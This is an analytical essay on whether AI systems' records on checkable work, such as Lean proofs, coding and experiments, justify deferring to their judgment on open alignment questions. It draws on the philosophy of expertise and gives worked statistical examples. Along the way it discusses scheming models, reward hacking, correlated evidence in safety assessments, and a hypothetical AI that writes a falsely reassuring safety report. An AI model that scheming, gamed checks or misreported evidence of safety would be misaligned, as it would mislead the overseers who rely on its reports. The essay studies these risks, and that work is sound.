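# Is success in checkable work evidence of sound judgment on open alignment questions?

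## Checkable work, uncheckable questions and why the gap matters

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems safe and faithful to the intentions of the people who build and use them. Researchers have not solved this problem for systems more capable than humans, and a leading proposal is to let AI systems do a growing share of the research. The proposal is promising because AI systems now have a strong record on tasks in mathematics, programming and machine-learning experiments where somebody checked the results. But alignment research also includes questions whose answers nobody can currently check, such as whether a new system that behaved well in every trial will still behave well once it has the means to do serious harm. People who hand such questions to an AI system because of its record elsewhere are inferring that it will do well on them too, and that inference may or may not be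 sound.

### What makes a task checkable

A task is checkable if a test, proof, experiment or later event can show whether its result is right without taking too much effort or money. Few tasks are fully checkable. A check may take more effort or money than the answer is worth, cover only part of what people care about, or come too late. A forecast of next year's harvest will be easy to check in a year, but that doesn't help a farmer who has to choose seed today. In practice, a question is uncheckable when no check is available before somebody must act on the answer.

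A formal proof is near the top of the scale, for example one written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. Lean confirms that the argument establishes the claim written at the top of the file, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains, but a person still has to confirm that this claim is the famous problem rather than a similar one. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different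 one.

A coding task with tests is somewhat less checkable. The tests run in seconds, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a program can pass them all without doing what its user wanted. A machine-learning experiment is slower and more expensive, because a researcher has to train a model with a new method, measure its score, and repeat the run to rule out luck. The result is still a number that another laboratory can try to reproduce.

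The interpretation of that number is harder to check. Suppose the new method halves the rate at which a model lies in an honesty test. The model may have become more honest or better at recognising the test. Further experiments can narrow the possibilities, but two competent researchers may agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the measurements imply for a more capable model in an untested setting.

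The judgment that a new and very capable system is safe enough to deploy is at the bottom of the scale. Deploying the system would test that judgment directly, but would be disastrous if the judgment was wrong. Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, a petri-dish experiment is safe but may reveal little about a drug's effect on patients, while giving them the drug reveals much more, possibly too late. Griffin contrasts this with commercial work, where developers could train an AI system to make money on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, then by running a company. The risk rises gradually, and even an irresponsible firm could learn something from the last step. Griffin sees no comparable series of steps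 for alignment, since nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence after its release had caused a catastrophe.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Alignment researchers describe this scale in terms of crisp and fuzzy tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses this distinction, which comes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

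A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge this very well, so they can train a machine on their verdicts. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgment of the answer is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct their mistake because they could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on the same recovery, because an overoptimistic verdict may lead people to deploy a dangerous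 system before anyone finds the mistake.

The verdict they have in mind is an "overall safety assessment". In the programme they describe, one generation of AI agents, Agent N, helps people study the next, Agent N+1. The research produces an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence), where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess its own successor. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so among many systems given a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 should turn out to be safe. They say that two of the tasks that go into the estimate are both indispensable and hard to supervise.

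One uncheckable question is how much researchers can infer about alignment from a proxy measurement. They cannot directly measure whether an advanced system would act against people when it had the chance, so they measure other things, such as answers in honesty tests, signals inside the network, or the behaviour of a smaller model that they have deliberately made misaligned. They must then judge how much each result applies to the real system in real use. Work on making AI systems more capable mostly avoids this problem because its benchmarks measure something close to what the developers want.

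The other task is to combine correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Each paper may be sound on its own terms and the combined conclusion may still be badly wrong. Suppose, for example, that an assessor begins at even odds, and that a study always gives a reassuring result if the system is not scheming and does so half the time if it is. With ten independent studies, a scheming system would pass them all with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so ten reassuring results bring the probability of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose that the shared theory has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every study gives a reassuring result either way. A scheming system then passes all ten with probability 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1, or about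 0.101, and the probability of scheming after ten reassuring results is 0.101/1.101, or roughly 9%. Ten further studies built on the same theory would hardly change that figure. The arithmetic is easy, but it takes judgment to notice that the papers share an assumption and to estimate the chance that it is false.

Leike himself thinks more of alignment research can be checked than the argument so far implies. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claimed that checking academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. His *Alignment is not solved* (2025) lists areas in which his colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other researchers have made progress measurable. In studies of how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, for instance, researchers can calculate what share of the strong model's ability the training recovered.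 For models in use, an auditing agent can try to provoke bad behaviour while another model scores the outcome. He adds that his field spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions of taste, and that people will be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher.

These are fair points, and they mean that AI systems can do a great deal of useful alignment work under ordinary supervision, but the hard part remains. Time is a poor guide to importance, because deciding whether the evidence suffices may take an afternoon and matter more than months of programming. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that apparently crisp tasks are full of small judgments. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model must choose which behaviour to look for, how to build the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Leike reports that his team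 spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

### The record so far

The question has become pressing because AI's record on checkable work has grown so fast. In July 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an OpenAI model had earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with three former medallists grading the answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and many mathematicians would have called it the most important open problem in their subject.

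This result has passed an unusually strict independent check. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day two outside bodies, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members of the two communities used several separate proof checkers, some of which have formal proofs of their own reliability. Yet no human fully understands the argument, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians can be confident in the theorem without having any opinion about Claude's judgment, because the checkers do not depend on that judgment.

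OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is larger and less settled. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that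 he has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without those problems, outsiders can see that the model is very capable, but not how often it fails or whether it can tell when it has failed.

In an earlier trial called First Proof, leading AI systems confidently offered proofs for all ten of the unpublished research problems that eleven mathematicians had released in early 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that two of the proofs survived expert review. Newer models would surely do better. But it took reviewers to find the eight failures, and they could not have found them if the questions had been uncheckable.

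In AI research, the evidence comes more from the companies' own accounts. Leike writes that by the end of 2025 Claude was producing almost all of the research code in his part of Anthropic, where people had still written most of it by hand at the start of that year. He also writes that Claude had passed the alignment team's interview on research ideas. No outsider has checked these claims, though the one about coding is believable. Public tests of programming ability are biased toward work that is easy to grade. *benchmarking real work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that common benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks, because grading them takes so much human effort, and may therefore overstate how well AI systems handle long pieces of real work.

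People would like to conclude that they can defer to AI systems, letting them decide and act where humans cannot check the result. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes full deference as AI systems doing virtually all of the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making the strategic decisions. He requires these systems to be free of scheming, competent at messy and conceptually confusing work, and wise, by which he means among other things that they have "good epistemics even in domains with poor or non-existent feedback loops". A system with good epistemics in this sense forms beliefs that fit the evidence and holds them with appropriate confidence, even when no result ever comes back to correct it. The first generation would not have to be perfect, since Greenblatt hopes that a good enough one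 would improve the wisdom and alignment of the next. He also allows for partial deference, in which people keep the decisions that they can still make better. Either way, somebody has to decide beforehand whether the systems' judgment is good enough, and the most readily available evidence is their record on other work.

An AI system's record of success on tasks that people can check supports trusting its judgment on open alignment questions, where they can't check the answers, only under certain conditions. The record must be genuine, the ability behind it must be general, the open questions must draw on that ability, and the system must apply it to them.

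## What a record in one field says about another

Inferring sound judgment on an open alignment question from an AI system's record requires that the record is genuine, the ability behind it is general, the question draws on that ability, and the system applies it there. Any of these conditions can fail while the other three hold. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

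### How each condition can fail

Suppose an applicant gets full marks in an aptitude test because a friend sent her the questions the night before. The test measures a general ability that the job needs and that she would use there, but her marks are no evidence of how much of it she has. An AI system's record is no evidence of its ability either if its training data contained the test questions, or if its developers drilled it on very similar ones. The same is true if the system found a way to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

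A genuine record may still rest on a narrow skill. Some people can name the weekday of any date in the last thousand years within seconds. People can learn to do this with a few rules and a lot of practice, so it doesn't require a general gift for mathematics. An insurer who hired someone for this skill to decide whether a model of flood damage was sound would probably be disappointed, even though the job calls for mathematical ability and the new employee would try hard.

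Real and broad ability may also be the wrong kind for the question. Collins, Evans and Weinel's *Expertise revisited II* (2016) discusses the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster. In the usual account, government scientists treated the contamination of the pastures as a problem about the half-lives of radioactive isotopes and their interaction with soil and vegetation. They left out the farmers, who knew how sheep live on those hills. The scientists were good at physics, but part of the problem required knowledge that skill in physics could not supply.

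The last condition fails when somebody has the right ability but doesn't use it to find the truth. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs. But to the extent that it does, competent researchers were not fully using their ability to find the truth. An AI system could likewise recognise that the evidence for a model's safety is weak and still write a reassuring report, because its training rewarded answers that people liked or because it has an aim of its own.

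More testing on checkable tasks helps determine whether the first two conditions hold. Researchers can write new questions that aren't in the training data and test the system in fields far from the ones where it excelled. The other two conditions concern the open question itself, so more successes with theorems and programs help much less in determining whether they hold.

### Trust without checking the answer

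The problem of whom to believe is much older than AI. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts who disagree. People can assess the issue themselves, or they can assess how reliable each expert is. The first is unpromising when people know far less than the experts, as alignment researchers will if AI systems come to surpass them. Several philosophers and sociologists have studied the second.

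Goldman, a philosopher, asks how a novice could have good reason to trust one expert over another, and thinks that track records may be the best evidence available. Novices can use them because an answer they can't check when it is given may become checkable later. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" while outsiders can't check it and "exoteric" once they can. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must know something other people don't, and luck is a poor explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the medicine that works from among thousands.

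Goldman is describing a record on earlier questions in the same domain, but he does not specify how wide a domain is. Anyone applying his account to AI systems has to decide that. If AI research is a single domain, successful machine-learning experiments are part of a system's record in it. If judging whether an honesty test will carry over to a more capable model is a separate domain, AI systems have hardly any record there. They could build one on alignment questions that time will settle. For example, if a system predicts that a certain training method will make models flatter their users, researchers can find out within months whether it was right. But AI systems could not safely build a record on the question of whether a superhuman system would turn against people.

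Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers think of it. Someone can know the answers to the secondary questions thoroughly and still be largely wrong on the primary ones. A language model that can summarise every published argument about scheming has shown secondary expertise, and its summary may impress a reader who mistakes this for primary expertise. Goldman makes a similar point about debates, where quick, smooth replies may reflect mastery of the subject or only good coaching.

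Where no record exists, people may look for agreement instead. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule when this helps. Let H be a claim, such as that a certain model is not scheming, and suppose that system A would endorse H with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A's endorsement then doubles the odds on H. Now system B endorses H as well. If B follows A 90% of the time whether or not H is true, the combined ratio is (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9), which is still 2, so B has added nothing. B's agreement counts only if

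P(B endorses H | A endorses H, H true) > P(B endorses H | A endorses H, H false).

If an expert would accept a claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false, then two such experts who accept it independently raise the odds that it is true fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they are not independent. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them are no better evidence than one. When AI models have learned from much the same text, and partly from each other's output, their agreement may also be weaker evidence than their number suggests.

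Experts assess each other too, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher described in 1993 how scientists do it. As Goldman summarises him, a scientist who uses "direct calibration" compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions. In "indirect calibration" she relies on the opinions of scientists she has assessed directly. (Calibration in this sense has little to do with the calibrated probabilities that a safety assessment needs.) Both methods begin from the scientist's own opinions, so they work well only if those opinions are mostly right.

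On open alignment questions, direct calibration could favour the worse system. Suppose researchers are right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions but cannot tell which 70%. A system that answered every question correctly would agree with them 70% of the time, so it would look worse than a system that imitated them and agreed 100% of the time. Nineteenth-century physicists who judged a colleague by his views on light would have marked him down for doubting the aether. Indirect calibration has the same problem, because if researchers trust one AI system for agreeing with them and let it assess its successor, their mistakes become part of the standard for both.

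The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "referred expertise" for skill from one field that people use in another, a subject that neither Goldman nor Kitcher, as Goldman reports him, deals with directly. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and from interactional expertise, the ability to understand and discuss that work without being able to do it. Their main example is the manager of a large physics project. Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, point out that this job seems impossible, because such managers must make technical decisions in sciences to which they have never contributed research, and the scientists who do contribute must accept those decisions. Collins and Sanders conclude from interviews with two directors that the managers succeed by combining interactional and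 referred expertise.

Gary Sanders, the second author, himself worked in three quite different branches of physics and astronomy. He set out to be a particle physicist and worked at the Los Alamos laboratory. According to an oral history at Caltech, he joined LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, in 1994, after Congress had cancelled the giant accelerator project he had been working on and just after Barry Barish had become LIGO's director. From 2004 until the start of 2021 he managed the design and construction of a very large optical telescope, according to Caltech's *Gary Sanders Retires from Managing Thirty Meter Telescope*.

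The skill that carried over was probably more specific than brilliance in research. In an interview with a leader of LIGO, CERN Courier quotes Sanders's view that running large science facilities takes experience and skills that research scientists do not usually have. Collins and colleagues later divided referred expertise into two kinds. "Technical referred expertise" is technical knowledge from one field applied in another, and it requires interactional expertise in the new field. "Referred discrimination" is skill in judging scientists, which a manager can use even in a field whose technical content she hasn't mastered. For instance, a seasoned manager knows that the champion of one approach will often insist that rival ideas cannot work and that his own is simple and ready to use, and she knows when to discount this.

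An AI system could plausibly have both. After running thousands of experiments, it might notice that an honesty test has leaked into a model's training data, or that a paper claims more than its results support. Still, the managers' success is limited evidence that good judgment carries over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Two interviews with directors of major projects are little evidence of how often people fail when they change fields. The managers also worked among specialists who could correct them, on instruments that could be tested against their intended sensitivity.

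Collins and Evans themselves put little weight on referred expertise outside such cases. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of their 2007 book, quotes their claim that "scientists cannot speak with much authority at all outside their narrow fields of specialization". The reviewer replies that this could be true only if the general lessons of studying one part of science in detail were worthless elsewhere, which most scientists would strenuously deny. The two positions are fairly close, because experience in one field may be worth something in another but too little to confer authority. How much it is worth depends on how strongly performance in the two fields is correlated.

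### An illustration with numbers

The numbers that follow are an illustration, and nobody has measured them for AI systems. Let X be performance in a checkable field and Y the quality of judgment on open alignment questions, both in standard deviations from the average of some population. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 2% of the population lies above +2 and about one in 32,000 above +4. With a correlation of ρ between X and Y, the best prediction of Y from a score of x is

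E[Y | X = x] = ρx.

Suppose that X and Y are related only through a general factor G, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. The correlation of a test with the factor is its loading. Let X have a loading of 0.6 and Y a loading of 0.5, so that

X = 0.6G + 0.8S and Y = 0.5G + 0.87T,

where S and T stand for whatever is peculiar to each and are independent of G and of each other. Then ρ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

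A score of +4 now predicts a Y of 0.3 × 4 = +1.2. Actual values of Y vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, so the chance that Y exceeds +2 is about 20%, compared with about 2% without the record. Such a record is therefore substantial evidence of outstanding judgment, though about four out of five systems with it would still fall short of +2.

If 3 of the 4 points came from drilling that improved performance only in that field, just the remaining point is evidence about G. The prediction for Y then falls to +0.3, and the chance that Y exceeds +2 falls to about 4%.

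An observer usually doesn't know how much drilling took place, and has more reason to suspect drilling when a single score is more extreme. On the bell curve, scores near +1 are about 1,800 times as common as scores near +4. If one candidate in a hundred had gained 3 points from drilling, about 95% of the candidates with a score of +4 would have been drilled, and the prediction for Y would be about +0.35. The exact figure depends on the thin tails of the bell curve, which real populations may not have. But developers drill AI systems on checkable tasks far more often than one time in a hundred. A standard method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model whenever an automatic check finds its answer correct.

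Testing a system in many fields partly solves this problem. Suppose a system averages only +2, but across ten varied fields, each with a loading of 0.6 on G and otherwise independent. What is peculiar to each field largely cancels out in the average, whose variance is 0.36 + 0.64/10 = 0.424. The prediction for Y is then (0.3/0.424) × 2, or about +1.4, with about a 25% chance that Y exceeds +2. An average of +2 across ten fields is therefore better evidence than +4 in one field, because the estimate of G is about +2.8 for the average but about +2.4 for the single score, much of which is likely to be peculiar to its field. Even an endless series of varied tests, which would reveal G exactly, would explain only a quarter of the variance in Y.

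The ten fields must also differ in more than content. In mathematics, programming and chemistry alike, a system can benefit from skill in working towards a check, such as making many attempts and keeping whatever passes. Suppose each field has a loading of 0.5 on such a skill, which is useless where there is no check, in addition to its 0.6 on G. Averaging the fields doesn't cancel out this shared part, so the variance of the average rises to about 0.65, the prediction for Y drops from +1.4 to about +0.9, and the chance that Y exceeds +2 drops to about 12%. A system that does well in ten checkable fields may have great general ability or great ability at checkable work, and an eleventh checkable field won't distinguish the two.

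### The correlation that nobody can measure

All these predictions depend on ρ. If ρ were 0.1, a score of +4 would predict a Y of only +0.4, with about a 5% chance that Y exceeds +2. If ρ were 0.6, the same score would predict +2.4, and the chance would be about 69%. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI system's record and still disagree about whether to defer to it, because they assume different correlations.

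Researchers would ordinarily settle this by measuring both quantities in many individuals. An employer can validate an aptitude test by giving it to applicants and comparing their scores with the quality of their work a few years later. This method doesn't work when Y is judgment on questions whose answers nobody can check, because Y can't be scored. Researchers could substitute expert ratings of the systems' answers for Y, but ρ would then measure how well a record predicts what experts find convincing, which is Kitcher's direct calibration again.

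Researchers can still measure a stand-in for Y, such as judgment on questions that look uncheckable at first but that later events decide. The results may be only weak evidence about Y, however. If checkable performance has a correlation of 0.5 with the stand-in, and the stand-in has a correlation of 0.7 with Y, the correlation between checkable performance and Y could still be anywhere from about −0.27 to +0.97. Narrowing that range requires further assumptions, for example that everything the three have in common comes from one general factor. Researchers would also have to estimate the 0.7 by argument, because it is itself a correlation with Y.

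People's scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, but a value of ρ measured in people may not work for a machine, because the formula applies only to individuals from the population in which somebody measured the correlation. For example, a pocket calculator's speed and accuracy in arithmetic might put it 10 standard deviations above the human average. If arithmetic and good judgment have a correlation of 0.3 among people, the formula predicts that the calculator's judgment is 3 standard deviations above average, better than that of nearly everyone alive. The prediction fails because the calculator's skill comes from a circuit built for arithmetic, while people who are good at arithmetic usually owe it partly to things that help with much else, such as memory, concentration and schooling.

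A language model can at least discuss any subject, which makes it much more like a person than a calculator is, but its training determines which of its abilities go together. A developer can use a great deal of computing power to train a model on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make practice easy, and little on questions without such checks. A person who became as good at mathematics would also have learned things from teachers, colleagues and ordinary life that improve judgment.

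Correlations across AI models don't depend on a comparison with people, and models' benchmark scores do show a general factor. But these correlations don't show whether extra training in mathematics will improve a particular model's judgment. Newer models tend to be larger and better trained than older ones, so almost any two abilities will rise together across generations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, yet a tall ten-year-old need not know more words than a short one. There are also few independent cases to study, because many models share data, methods or an ancestor.

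### Do human tests measure the same thing in AI systems?

Correlations borrowed from people have a further problem, because the same test may measure different things in people and in language models. Psychologists who compare groups of people need a test to have "measurement invariance", which means that individuals with equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. To check for it, they fit the same factor model to each group. They first check whether every part of the test has the same loading in both groups, and then whether individuals at the same level of the factor get the same scores on average. They can interpret a difference in scores as a difference in ability only if the test passes.

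There are good reasons to expect failures when one of the groups is made up of language models. Among people, a large vocabulary is a fair sign of general ability, because somebody who knows many rare words has usually read widely, inferred meanings from context and remembered them. Most of those words appear many times in a language model's training text, so its vocabulary is a much weaker sign of its other abilities. In the illustration, a vocabulary test's loading on G might be 0.6 among people and 0.2 among models. The test's correlation with Y would then fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and a score of +4 would predict +0.4 instead of +1.2, even if G mattered equally for judgment in both groups.

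Tests for people also leave out abilities that their designers can take for granted. A medical exam doesn't test whether a candidate will notice that two pages of a patient's file contradict each other, or remember in the afternoon what she concluded in the morning, because almost everyone who can pass the exam can do these things. An AI system might pass without having these abilities, and nobody could tell from its score that they were missing.

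Researchers can detect some of these differences. They can reword a question, or change its names and figures, and see whether a model that solved the original still solves the variant. If it often fails, its original score partly reflected memory of the text. They can also check whether test scores that correlate in people also correlate in models. With enough independent models, researchers could get a usable estimate of the loading of X, but not of Y, because neither people nor models have scores for Y. The evidence about people is still better in one way, because later events have settled some of the questions on which distinguished experts gave opinions outside their own fields.

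## Experts who left their fields

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for his work on the chemical bond. In 1970 he published a book that recommended large daily doses of vitamin C against the common cold, and he later claimed that they also helped against cancer. In 1976 he and Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who took the vitamin had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who had not. But the study wasn't randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, published in 1979 and 1985, then compared vitamin C with a placebo in cancer patients and found no benefit. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, as Ballantyne recounts in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He was partly right about colds, since later trials found that regular doses shorten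 them slightly but don't prevent them in most people.

Kary Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He denied that HIV causes AIDS. One of the clearest refutations came from Britain, where contaminated clotting products had infected about 1,200 haemophilia patients with HIV. Among patients with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 of those without HIV died each year, the same rate as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the annual death rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Researchers published these figures in 1995, and Mullis repeated his doubts in his 1998 autobiography.

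Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering HIV. In April 2020 he claimed that somebody had inserted pieces of HIV into the new coronavirus in a laboratory. Other scientists pointed out that the matching sequences were so short that they appear by chance in many unrelated organisms. Montagnier was a virologist, so distance from his field can't explain this mistake.

### Ballantyne's argument

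Ballantyne, a philosopher, uses Pauling as his first example of epistemic trespassing, which happens when experts in one field pass judgment in another where they lack competence. A field in his sense is a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university discipline. An expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong, and Newton was an expert on the physics of his day even though many of his views were mistaken.

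Experts who trespass on another field lack its evidence, its skills or both. Ballantyne thinks they can study the field's questions but shouldn't be confident in their answers.

Most trespassing is harder to notice than Pauling's, because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Whether an AI model is scheming is probably hybridized too, since it involves machine learning, statistics and the study of strategic behaviour.

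Suppose a geologist is confident about what caused the extinction but knows that climatologists have relevant evidence she couldn't interpret well. She has reached her answer without some of what a reliable answer requires, so she should be less confident in it. This gives her grounds to question how she formed her belief, though the evidence about the extinction itself hasn't changed. Ballantyne considers the reply that one good method is enough, just as a mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine can ignore another test that takes several hours. But the geologist's case is different, because once she recognises that the question is hybridized, she has reason to doubt that geology alone can answer it.

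She could keep her confidence if she had a good defence for it. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, which is fair to say of astrology. But researchers often dismiss fields they don't know, and showing that a field is worthless usually requires knowing it. She might instead say that her own field's evidence settles the question, but then she would have to explain why well-informed people still disagree about it.

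Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills carry over, and he agrees that this can happen. In an experiment published in 1941, schoolboys shot air guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But the new task was very similar to the old one. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and about three quarters gave a number. One child who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

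Ballantyne gives two further reasons for doubt. Trespassers have no track record in the new field, and in experiments even small changes of subject or setting have prevented people from using what they knew. They also lack background knowledge. "Consider alternative explanations" is good advice in any field, but somebody new to medicine won't know which alternatives are plausible. *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, a short summary of the argument that Ballantyne wrote with the psychologist Dunning, argues that experts' prospects of success get worse the further they stray from their own field. An expert who knows that two fields share the same deep structure has better reason for confidence.

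These doubts don't all apply equally to AI systems. A language model may have been trained on nearly everything that alignment researchers have published, so it is less likely than Pauling was to lack the new field's evidence or background knowledge. It may still lack the skill to interpret that evidence.

Ballantyne proposes that trespassers learn the second field, hold back, or check their answers with a colleague who knows that field. If the colleague thinks an answer sounds right, it becomes more reasonable to believe.

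### Who counts as a trespasser

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. One of Ballantyne's trespassers is the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom philosophers of religion accuse of ignoring the real issues. Smith answers that Dawkins has worked mainly on religion for at least a decade, and that it isn't obvious why the subject should belong to philosophers rather than clergy or sociologists. Experts usually get their standing from others in their group, and Smith calls it epistemic squatting when a group goes on certifying its members long after its ideas have stopped working. He accuses string theorists of this for promising tests that never came, and a school of American macroeconomists for using models that bore little resemblance to reality.

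Smith also thinks Ballantyne leaves out the benefits of trespassing. Outsiders bring ideas that insiders don't have. In one study he cites, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group thought of more novel solutions for the other two than for itself. Competition from outsiders can also make insiders improve, as Smith thinks happened when Nate Silver moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And outsiders are freer to contradict a consensus. Smith's example is Zeynep Tufekci, a writer who argued for masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic while health authorities advised against them. *Friend or Foe?* (2024), a paper in the journal *Social Epistemology*, likewise credits trespassers with some major scientific discoveries.

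Another reply is that Ballantyne treats fields as more separate than they are. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge rejects it because the patient can't get the nutrition that a transplant requires. The blood specialist has responsibly overruled a colleague in the colleague's own field, because both know a good deal about medicine and she knows more about this patient. Whether she can do so depends on how much the two fields have in common on the question at hand. By that standard, an AI system with a good record in machine learning is closer to its own field when it judges whether an honesty test had enough trials than when it judges whether the result would hold for a far more capable system.

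Ballantyne's principle is consistent with much of this, since someone who has enough of another field's evidence and skills isn't trespassing in his sense. Smith's point about boundaries is harder to reconcile with it in alignment research. Calling a mathematician a trespasser there assumes that alignment researchers have the evidence and skills to answer their questions reliably or responsibly, and nobody has shown that they do for the open questions.

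### What happens on average

Famous failures can't show how often experts fail outside their fields, because nobody has counted how many experts have given opinions there. More than 600 people have won Nobel Prizes in the sciences. Three notorious failures would be 1% of the laureates who have given confident opinions on other subjects if 300 have done so, but 30% if only ten have. Laureates' sensible remarks on other subjects are also rarely remembered. The successes that Smith lists can't show how often experts succeed outside their fields either, since they also lack a total to compare them with.

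*The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, provides the largest body of data on scientists who change direction, covering millions of papers and patents. The study measured how far a paper's authors had moved by comparing the journals it cited with those they had cited in earlier work. A paper counted as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% in its field and year. Among the papers whose authors had moved least, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those whose authors had moved furthest. The penalty also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 in 2020, even though papers on that subject were attracting unusual attention.

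Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and newcomers may get fewer because nobody in the field knows them. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee assessing an earlier version of the paper raises other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The referee also questions measuring distance by journals rather than fields, and thinks the paper includes too little discussion of the benefits of moving.

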